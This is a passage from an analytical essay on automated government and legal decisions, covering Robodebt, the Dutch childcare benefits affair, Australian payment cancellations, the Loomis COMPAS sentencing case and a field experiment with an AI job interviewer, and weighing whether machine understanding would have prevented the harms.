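People on benefits are especially likely to resemble the first woman, because irregular or interrupted work is a common reason for needing support. Students also fit the method badly because the academic and tax years do not coincide, according to an Austaxpolicy article whose author wrote an expert report on averaging for the public inquiry into the scheme.

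Deanna Amato had received benefits as a student. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), Centrelink averaged her income for 2011–12, concluded that she had under-reported it from April to June 2012, and raised a debt of A$2,754. It sent eight letters to her old address, which she had no duty to update because she was no longer on benefits. She learned of the debt only when Centrelink took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she sued, Centrelink obtained records from her former employer and her bank, and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48.

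### The burden of proof

Before Robodebt, the department already matched tax records against benefit records, but a mismatch only prompted an investigation. Each year, compliance officers took the 20,000 or so most suspicious files, read them, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department set out to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and it treated the tax figure as sufficient evidence unless the recipient disproved it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made this comparison, and the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints its account.

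Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. Someone who claims that you owe them money normally has to prove it, but recipients had to prove that they did not owe it. They had to do this for periods up to about five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

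Many people never took part in the process. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people contacted the department, so its managers could have predicted that most debts would be based on averaging alone. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online version. Answering could also harm people. The letter asked them to confirm a figure, and some did so because it was their correct income for the year, without being warned that the department would then spread it across fortnights in which they had not worked.

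The government had an argument for this arrangement. In 2017 an in-house lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that officials could rely on averaged income as a last resort when a recipient had been given the chance to provide information but had not done so. A benefits agency may reasonably stop paying someone who refuses to supply information it needs, but a debt is a claim about the past, and a person's silence is not evidence of which fortnights she worked in. As Amato's lawyers argued, failing to answer a letter does not make an unreliable calculation reliable. The department could also have obtained better evidence, because it had legal powers to question employers and banks. In Amato's case it used those powers as soon as it faced a court.

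### What claimants said about being heard

The department designed the process to keep people away from its staff. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the department drew on behavioural science advice and deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. Managers told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. The debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated.

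Those who did reach a human being often fared no better. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Royal Commission into Robodebt* includes the account of a woman who was homeless after fleeing family violence and was spending her benefit on food and medicine. When her payment was smaller than usual, she called Centrelink. "I was not met with concern for my wellbeing", she said. Staff told her she had a debt and needed to prove she did not owe it. The New Daily (2022) reports that a young woman took her records to a Centrelink office to dispute a A$12,000 debt. Staff said they could not help and that she should just pay, and she borrowed from a payday lender.

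Both women spoke to a person. The person on the phone could have understood what losing part of a payment means to someone who is homeless, and the person at the counter could have read the young woman's records, but both lacked permission, time or inclination to act on what they heard. This contact did not satisfy the claimants, and it would not meet the standard of meaningful review that European regulators apply under Article 22.

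Hundreds of people wrote to the court about the first settlement, and Murphy was struck by how many described shame at being wrongly branded welfare cheats. Some said they had contemplated suicide, and one mother told him that her son had killed himself after the government demanded repayment of a debt that she says he did not owe. The software had no way to detect this distress, but ministers could have known about it because newspapers were reporting such cases by January 2017. The scheme continued for almost three more years. According to The Canberra Times, Holmes wrote that the scheme's designers had paid "little to no regard" to the individuals it would affect.

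### The legal finding and the compensation

The Social Security Act bases entitlement on actual fortnightly income, so averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government conceded this in Amato's case in November 2019. In 2021 Murphy declared debt decisions invalid where officials had relied on averaged tax data without other evidence, such as evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. He found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

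In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The Commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including the former minister Scott Morrison.

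By the end of May 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The department corrected those debts but otherwise continued as before. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to believe in a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands more documents, which the claimants' lawyers used to allege misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless misuse of official power.

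That claim led to a second settlement. The judge who approved it, Beach (2026), wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that those who designed and promoted the scheme had acted in "contumelious disregard of individual rights". The judge also thought the case for misfeasance was stronger for the period after the problems became public in 2017. The government agreed to pay up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of refunding the money it had collected and the A$112 million settlement of 2021. People from whom it wrongly took money can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them loss. Claimants may instead ask for an individual assessment, through which they can receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness.

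The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* said that fixed payments were expected between that month and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. Claimants seeking individually assessed payments will have to assemble evidence again, this time of harm that in some cases began more than ten years earlier.

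### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of working parents' childcare costs, and parents pay the rest. The tax administration pays the benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates. For years, if a parent could not show that she had paid her full share, officials held that she had no right to any benefit and reclaimed the whole year's amount.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parent must pay €2,000, but she can document paying only €1,500. The missing €500 is about 4% of the cost. A proportionate rule would reclaim the same share of her benefit, about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would owe the full €10,000. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they labelled as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and many families fell deeply into debt.

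In December 2020 a committee of the Dutch parliament published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed parliament for passing a strict law with too little room for hardship, and officials for pursuing suspected fraud in groups with too little regard for the individual parent. It also blamed the administrative courts, which should have protected people against the state but had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in 2024.

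From 2013, the tax administration used an algorithm at an earlier step. This risk classification model learned from past cases to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why an application had scored so highly. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model took into account whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority called this unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

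Some families came to officials' attention without a risk score from the model. In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman reported on 232 families who all used the same childminding agency. Officials had stopped these families' benefits because they suspected the agency of fraud.

The model therefore caused some of the unequal treatment. Of two parents with the same missing receipt, the one without Dutch citizenship was more likely to be checked and so to lose the year's benefit. But the model was not the source of the rule that a missing receipt should cost a year's benefit, or the reason parents who tried to explain were turned away. Choosing families by lottery would have been fairer, but those chosen would still have faced equally ruinous demands for repayment.

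### Whether better understanding would have prevented the wrongs

The objection to machine decisions looks strongest in the case of Robodebt. The software's designers built in the crude assumption that everyone earns the same amount every fortnight. A system that better accounted for irregular work would have avoided many false debts. It could not have calculated the first woman's fortnightly earnings from her annual total, which did not contain that information, but it would have treated the total as a reason to look for payslips. This requires machine understanding only in the least demanding sense, using information correctly. A caseworker in 2010 did it routinely, and a simple program with access to fortnightly payroll data could do it without understanding what it is like to lose a job.

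But accuracy alone would not have made the demands lawful. The clearest example is the second woman, who did owe A$2,275. If the department had relied only on averaging in her case, its decision would have been invalid under Murphy's declaration, even though the sum was correct. The law allowed the department to raise a debt only if it had grounds for doing so, and a figure that happened to be correct did not provide them. The department would first have needed evidence that she earned at a steady rate. A more perceptive system would have helped only by leading somebody to collect that evidence.

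It is also hard to attribute the scheme to a lack of understanding, because several people understood it. The lawyers saw in 2014 that averaging did not fit the statute, and tribunal members repeatedly explained the fault. If the software had recognised and flagged the problem, its warning would have gone to the same managers. Similarly, in the Netherlands, Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote a memo in 2017 concluding that the agency had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it.

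The Dutch affair suggests that people can understand a family's situation and still enforce a harsh rule against it. Officials had the parents' letters, and judges saw the parents in court. Many of them must have understood that a family could not repay a year of childcare costs and that the original mistake was trivial. They enforced the demand because they believed the law required it. A machine that understood the parents' distress as well as any human, but interpreted the law the same way, would have demanded the same repayment, so the parents needed a milder rule or someone with the power to make an exception.

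A defender of the objection can answer that those judges failed to understand what the repayment rule was for. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the Dutch government, changed its reading and held that the tax administration could take proportionality into account. Parliament had not amended the relevant law, so the judges had apparently had some room to interpret it less harshly all along. They might have found that room sooner if they had asked what purpose was served by reclaiming €10,000 over a missing €500. This is a fair point about responding to reasons, but trained human judges have that capacity if anyone does, and evidently having it did not ensure that they used it.

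### Indifference at scale

Another reply is that people were indifferent, but automation let them be indifferent to far more people at once. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports the Royal Commission's conclusion that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016 the automated scheme sent out 20,000 notifications a week. Officers who had to telephone each of those people would have heard the same explanation about casual work thousands of times, and some would have objected or closed the files. Paying them would also have reduced the projected savings, which depended on involving as few staff as possible.

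The basic injustice did not depend on automation. During 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still raised debts from averaged tax data when people did not reply. Later the online platform worked so badly that the department brought in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. The scheme became less automated but kept producing unlawful debts, because the new staff worked under the old rule. The Dutch tax administration also harmed tens of thousands of families through a process in which officials examined files by hand.

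Automation thus made Robodebt faster and cheaper, and removed many of the chances employees had to notice that something was wrong. This is a serious objection to automation, but it differs from the objection that machines cannot understand people. It would apply even to a system that understood people well, if the system let an agency avoid dealing with those it harmed and managers could set aside its conclusions as easily as they set aside their lawyers' advice. It also suggests different remedies, such as starting slowly, publishing tribunal decisions and stopping when many of them go against the agency.

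The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, plain explanations and published business rules that outside experts could inspect. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit such systems, and called for more face-to-face support and for staff to consider each person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt. Terry Carney, a social security lawyer and former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging had helped prompt new legal advice in 2018, doubts that such measures go far enough. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms under way protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes. A right to review does little for someone who never receives the letter, and it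 does not affect a government's wish to find savings among people badly placed to resist.

### Payment cancellations for jobseekers

A later Australian case comes closer to the objection's first premise, that a decision-maker must understand the person. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, a computer system records penalties against unemployed people who miss appointments or other obligations, and they can eventually lose their benefit. Parliament changed the law in 2022 to let officials consider a person's circumstances and choose whether to cancel their payment, but the responsible agencies did not change the system to match. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the agencies had cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024 without the consideration the law now required.

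The legislature had given officials the power to cancel payments only if they first considered the person's circumstances, so these cancellations were illegitimate even in Stone and Mittelstadt's strict sense. Some of the 964 might have lost their payments even if an official had done this, but they could still complain that nobody with authority to spare them had made the decision. The condition is much weaker than a duty to understand, because an official could meet it by reading the file and weighing any good excuse, without appreciating what a month with no income would be like.

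The government had paused payment cancellations while it dealt with the legal problems. It restarted them in October 2026, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). Welfare groups had urged it not to, warning that legal questions remained unresolved and that people could be left without money for food or rent.

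Giving officials discretion helps only if the process lets them use it. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes newer Australian assessment programs in which a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. A claimant might convince a human reviewer that the first result was wrong and still have to accept the software's second result.

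## Risk scores in sentencing: the Loomis case

American judges can ignore the software's output when sentencing, unlike the Australian reviewers, who can only order another assessment. Many states still give judges a risk score, which uses the records of earlier offenders to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. A Wisconsin judge saw such a score before sending Eric Loomis to prison, and Loomis argued on appeal that the judge should not have considered it. The state's highest court disagreed in 2016 but limited how judges may use the scores. Much of Loomis's argument would apply equally to a score that a probation officer had calculated by hand, so the case tests objections to prediction as well as to machines.

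### The charges and the score

According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. They charged him with five crimes, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets the judge consider them when sentencing the defendant for the crimes he or she admits.

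The judge ordered a background report on Loomis, which came with a risk assessment from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe (now Equivant). COMPAS uses the offender's criminal file and an interview. Its risk assessment is a bar chart that scores, from one to ten, the risk of offending before trial, of reoffending generally and of reoffending violently. A separate section lists needs, such as housing or drug treatment, that a support programme could address.

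The risk scores are based mostly on criminal history, which the offender can no longer change, though a few items, such as drug use and criminal associates, can change. Loomis's report listed 21 questions with his answers, which included 12 arrests, at least five returns to custody while on parole, and four new charges or arrests while on probation. All three of his risk scores were high.

The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them as a factor in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. The maximum was seventeen and a half years, and the judge imposed a total of six years' confinement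 and five years' supervision.

### Secrecy, group data and gender

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of the scores had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis said he could not check the scores' accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula as a trade secret. The judges replied that he could check his 21 answers and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

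That reply addresses only half of the complaint, because Loomis could have corrected the number of arrests but could not dispute how much each arrest counted. An expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the sentencing judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the Supreme Court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. She called her court's lack of understanding "a significant problem" and thought her colleagues were wrong to refuse a brief from Northpointe.

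In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a tenant who had even less information than Loomis. Carmen Arroyo wanted her severely injured son to live with her, but a screening program flagged him as having a disqualifying criminal record and gave no details. He had never been convicted of anything. The manager of her apartment complex turned him away without knowing what the supposed record contained. Rubel and colleagues argue that withholding such information wrongs people, apart from any material harm, because they need it to understand their situation and respond to it. This is a complaint about explainability, and publishing the formula would answer it in Loomis's case.

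Loomis also claimed a right to an individualised sentence, a long-standing principle in Wisconsin. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes risk assessment as predicting how groups behave. According to the state's corrections department, for example, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The judges accepted that letting the score decide a sentence would raise constitutional problems. But they held that when a judge weighs the score with other evidence, it adds to what she knows about the defendant and so helps her individualise the sentence.

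Loomis's remaining complaint was that COMPAS took gender into account. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. Loomis thought being male counted as a risk factor, while the state said COMPAS compared each offender with others of the same gender. The first method would give men higher scores than women with the same record, while the second could give women higher scores, because a record that is ordinary among men may stand out among women.

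The judges held that using gender makes the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants too, and that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on his gender. They have a good point about prediction, since a tool that ignores gender tends to overstate women's risk. But gender, like the runners' shoe colour, could predict well without being a normative reason to keep a man in prison longer.

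### Considering a score without relying on it

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent. It ruled that judges may use COMPAS scores to help them divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

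The court required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores are based on group data, that there is concern the scores may be harsher on minority offenders, that no study had validated them in Wisconsin, and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing.

These rules are hard to apply to someone like Loomis. If a judge concludes that he cannot live safely in the community, the judge has in effect decided to send him to prison, so a permitted use of the score becomes a forbidden one. The chief justice, Patience Roggensack, tried to clarify the ruling by writing that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. An appeal court can rarely tell which a judge has done. The sentencing judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation, but he later said that the sentence would have been the same without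 it. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". The judge may have been sincere, but people cannot reliably tell what they would have decided if they had not seen a number.

Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) treats the ruling as a tentative American step towards a right like the one in Article 22, because the ruling keeps a human judge involved. Courts still have to decide how much reliance on risk scores is too much, as they do with credit scores after the SCHUFA ruling. The Wisconsin rule also tests the judge's explanation more than her understanding, since a judge who has barely looked at the defendant's file can satisfy much of the rule by listing his convictions.

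### How accurate the scores are

The studies before the court reached different conclusions. A New York study found COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 California study judged its general score acceptable but not its score for violence. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated as low risk.

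Northpointe replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Researchers then proved that an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness if the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ.

The technology has changed less since then than talk of AI in courtrooms suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research published mainly between 2010 and 2025, most of it American. They conclude that most risk tools in use still rely on older statistical methods, and that COMPAS itself appears to add up weighted factors roughly linearly. The only deployed tool they found that uses more advanced machine learning is at Pennsylvania's parole board. Such methods work best on complex material like images or text, whereas a risk tool typically uses a short list of facts about age, work and criminal record.

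The accuracy of these tools is often measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended was given a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, with values from 0.64 to 0.73. For tools used in sentencing, the larger studies found values from 0.57 to 0.75. At 0.7, a tool ranks about three in ten such pairs wrongly. Scores with that error rate are useful for describing a population, but they are a weak basis for deciding years of one person's life.

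The scores also seem to affect judges less than critics feared. Susienka writes that COMPAS was meant to be one aid among several but has often become a stand-alone tool, and that it has led to longer sentences for Black offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. Their evidence makes wholesale deference unlikely, though it doesn't rule out that some judges deferred to a score.

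### The case for individualised judgment

Loomis's complaint about group data would remain even if COMPAS were public, much more accurate and equally accurate for every race. It depends on what legal philosophers call individual justice, the principle that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this principle. A predictive model generalises however many features it uses, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features.

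Susienka expresses the complaint from the defendant's side, saying she deserves a judgment about her own case and not "a report about people like me in certain limited respects". One such respect was the number of arrests. Loomis had twelve, and the tool's designers had decided that this was a relevant similarity between him and other men with twelve arrests. Someone else might have grouped him with fathers, or with people who had recently found work, and reached a different estimate.

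People outside philosophy also find this compelling. In *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, Binns (2018) recalls an experiment in which participants considered hypothetical automated decisions. One participant objected to software that refused a man a loan by comparing him with earlier borrowers, because "He isn't the same person". As Binns puts it, even if everyone so far with certain features has acted one way, the next person with those features might act differently.

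A natural reply is that the software needs more information to recognise the exceptions. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 people a high-risk score, and 600 of them reoffend. Researchers then find that another fact, perhaps whether a person has stable housing, divides the 1,000 into a group of 400, of whom 360 (90%) reoffend, and a group of 600, of whom 240 (40%) reoffend.

The prediction is more accurate. A court that expected all 1,000 people to reoffend would have been wrong about 400 of them. If it expects only the 400 people in the smaller group to reoffend, it will be wrong about 280: the 40 in that group who do not reoffend and the 240 in the larger group who do.

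But on paper, each of those 40 people is identical to 360 people who reoffend. The improvement has made their position worse by raising their estimated risk from 60% to 90%. Another fact might move one of them into a safer group, but it would leave other people misplaced.

The extra information may also change nothing in practice. If a court treats any risk above 35% as grounds for prison, all 1,000 people still exceed that threshold. The court cannot derive the threshold from statistics, because it depends on how many people the court is willing to imprison needlessly to prevent one crime.

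Researchers cannot keep dividing the groups indefinitely, because small groups contain too few people to estimate a reliable rate, and a group of one has no rate at all. Binns contrasts this counting with the all-knowing intellect imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which could work out the future from the position of every particle. It would know whether a man was going to reoffend, so it would never say he was 60% likely to. Real tools have only recorded cases, and some of the most useful cases are missing. If courts imprison most people with high scores, there will be little evidence about what those people would have done if released.

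### Whether reasons and intentions are more than extra data

A person can give a judge something that seems different from another database entry. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) argues that predictive algorithms are displacing courts' traditional attempt to know a defendant's intentions, motivations and moral capabilities. Whether losing that knowledge differs in kind from judging a defendant by too broad a group depends on why the court wants it.

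Suppose one of the 40 tells the judge that he stole a car because his brother had threatened him, that the brother has since moved abroad, and that he has decided never to do anything like it again. If the judge wants to predict whether he will reoffend, all of this is evidence. People who committed crimes because a relative threatened them may well reoffend less once the relative has gone. A tool could in principle record the threat and the brother's move and put the man in a lower-risk group. For predicting reoffending, then, understanding his reasons differs only in degree from sorting him into a more specific group.

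The threat also affects what he deserves. A man who steals under threat is less to blame than one who steals for fun, even if statistics showed that both were equally likely to steal again. Dividing the 1,000 into smaller groups could not establish this, because blame concerns the justification for punishing him, not the chance of another crime.

His decision to change is harder to classify. A forecaster would ask how many people who announce such decisions stick to them. The judge could ask that too, but she could also treat the decision as his to make, question him about it, attach conditions and hold him to his word. She would then be responding to him as someone who can act for reasons, which seems to be what defenders of individual justice most want to preserve. But she would also be taking a risk on behalf of his possible victims, who also deserve to be taken seriously, so she cannot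 responsibly ignore the forecast just because he speaks well.

### Huq's reply

Huq does not think any of this gives people a general right to have a human judge them. He answers the demand for individualised judgment by arguing that humans generalise too. A judge who believes that a young man with many arrests will offend again has usually learned this from earlier defendants. Her reference group exists only in her memory, which probably gives too much weight to the worst cases. Designers can give a machine facts about the individual, and judges can rely on averages, so individual evidence need not be exclusive to human judgment. Huq adds that governments require seat belts and vaccinations based on population-wide evidence, and asks why such evidence should not also be good enough for predictive decisions about bail and parole.

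The comparison with humans is effective against the view that judges do not generalise, but the comparison with seat belts is less convincing. A seat-belt law places a small burden on everybody, while a sentence places a very heavy one on a person the court has singled out. People can reasonably demand better evidence about themselves as the burden on them grows.

Huq makes an exception for findings about the past. He borrows the example of a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who sees the screen forms a belief that depends on its actual colour, whereas someone in another room who guesses blue would guess the same whatever the colour was. Likewise, if a court found people guilty because nine-tenths of similar people were guilty, its verdict on each defendant would be the same whether or not he had committed the crime, so the threat of punishment would give him no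 reason to obey the law. Huq considers this a problem for deterrence, which he says is the state's interest, not the individual's.

That last step needs more argument, because an individual also has a strong interest in being able to stay out of prison by obeying the law. And sentencing is only partly predictive, although Huq counts it among the predictive decisions. Wisconsin judges must consider the gravity of the offence and the offender's character as well as the need to protect the public, and much of that concerns what the person has already done.

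The best reply to Huq is that a human judge, however much she generalises, can also respond to what the defendant says. COMPAS cannot take into account an explanation that its designers did not anticipate. But a response may not help the defendant. In Loomis, the sentencing judge heard Loomis's account of the shooting, found it inconsistent with the facts, and treated the dropped charges as "a serious, aggravating factor". This was fully individualised judgment of Loomis's own conduct and words, and it may have harmed him more than the score did. Its advantage was that his lawyer could protest and the judge had to explain why he did not believe Loomis.

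In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework, a human judge can see relevant signs that software misses, such as remorse, but a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue can add noise to the decision. Huq notes that differences between judges grew sharply after 2005, when the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory and so gave judges more discretion. One study estimated that being assigned to a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. Studies of probation officers found that predictions became less accurate when officers overrode risk scores. In a short Psyche essay, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq repeats the argument and traces such findings back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954.

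These results bear more on prediction than on sentencing as a whole. A judge who departs from a score because the defendant acted under threat may predict less accurately but sentence more fairly. The growing differences between judges are more troubling, since judges may respond differently to two defendants with the same story. Binns acknowledges that his own view faces this problem, because individual justice can conflict with consistency and some people may receive human attention while others do not.

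### Prediction by people and by machines

One study that Abrahamson cited found that a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests performed as well as COMPAS. A probation officer could plausibly have looked up those four facts about Loomis in a printed table, without any software. Loomis could not then have complained about secrecy, because anyone could read the table. His objections to group data and to the use of gender would have been just as strong, so they are objections to prediction, whether or not a machine is involved.

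A program could also set sentences without predicting anything, by applying a fixed scale of penalties to past offences. Susienka would still object that no human being bore the moral weight of the sentence. Solove and Matsumi (2024) also locate the problem in the machine, arguing that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people and favour what is easy to quantify. That is a fair description of COMPAS, but it also fits the printed table. It may fit a language model less well, since such a model can process a defendant's whole statement and generate questions for him. This raises the question of whether the model would be responding to his reasons, which hardly arises with COMPAS because it takes in 21 answers and displays its results as three bars.

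The objections to punishing people on predictions are serious whether a person or a machine makes the prediction. A longer sentence for someone with a high score punishes him for crimes he has not committed, and 400 of the 1,000 people in the example above would never commit them. By the time of sentencing, he also cannot change much of what raises his score, such as his age or the date of his first arrest. Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, warned in 2014 that using such characteristics in sentencing could undermine individualised justice.

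On the other side, judges have always had to consider public safety. A judge who refuses to look at statistics still has to guess who is dangerous, and is likely to guess less accurately.

A common compromise caps the sentence at what the offender deserves and considers risk only below that cap. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quotes scholars who say that courts should not use risk to give offenders "more time than they morally deserve", and the first use of COMPAS it permits is to keep low-risk people out of prison. This protects defendants from the worst abuse but does not remove the unfairness between them. Suppose two men commit the same crime and each deserves up to four years. One gets probation because his risk score is low. The other scores higher because he is younger and was first arrested at an earlier age, so he serves four years. He gets no more than he deserves, but the difference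 between the two sentences comes from how other men with his record have behaved. He would have the same complaint if the judge had found his risk in a printed table.

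## Job interviews conducted and scored by AI

Some newer hiring systems hold a conversation, so unlike COMPAS, they can take in an unexpected explanation. An AI voice agent combines a language model with speech recognition and a synthetic voice, so it can ask a job applicant about a gap in her employment and base its next question on her answer. If people object to machine decisions because they have no chance to explain themselves, such an interviewer should partly address the objection.

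### A field experiment with an AI interviewer

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested such an agent at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. The jobs were entry-level and paid roughly $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. Of the eligible applications, 40,103 were randomly assigned to the AI, 13,557 to human recruiters, and 13,396 to a group in which applicants could choose between the two.

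Applicants heard at the start of the call that the interviewer, Anna, was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision. Anna used the same interview guide as the recruiters, which listed up to 14 topics, including shift work, career goals and previous jobs, and left room for follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to offer a job.

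Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer and 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The share who started work was 6.62% against 5.63%, and the share still employed a month later was 5.42% against 4.62%. Most of the company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would conduct worse interviews.

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it collected more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Some of that gap is probably because recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed to meet a requirement. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive, and that the AI interviewed more consistently while still responding to what each applicant said.

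Of the applicants who chose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Convenience may explain much of this, since they could take the AI's call whenever they liked, including straight after the invitation. Only 14% of the applicants invited to take a survey completed it. They rated the two kinds of interview as about equally fair and found the AI less natural, but 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person. About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine, and 7% because of technical failures. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human ones.

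The experiment covers one company and one kind of job, and a month is a short time to judge a hire. After the experiment ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company, which had supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Still, random assignment on this scale is strong evidence that a machine can find out what a recruiter needs to know. This is understanding in the least demanding sense of using information correctly. The results do not show that applicants felt understood, and everyone who spoke to Anna knew that a person would make the hiring decision.

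### The dehumanisation argument

*AI recruitment algorithms and the dehumanization problem* (Fritts and Cabrera, 2021) starts from a 2019 survey of 484 human resources professionals, whose most common ethical worry about hiring algorithms was that they would "dehumanise" recruitment. Fritts and Cabrera take this to mean removing the human presence from an activity. The word's usual meaning, regarding people as less than human, doesn't fit the worry about CV filters. Removing the human presence is often harmless, as when a robot vacuums a floor, so they need a reason to think it is wrong in hiring.

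Their reason is that hiring begins a relationship, and algorithms bring "artificial values" into it. The idea comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that Twitter replaces the many things people want from conversation with a simple score of likes and retweets. Artificial values are set by someone else and are clearer than people's own. A programmer gives a hiring algorithm an exact weight for each quality, whereas a human judge usually could not say how much grace matters compared with earnestness, and the applicant in front of her may change her mind about it.

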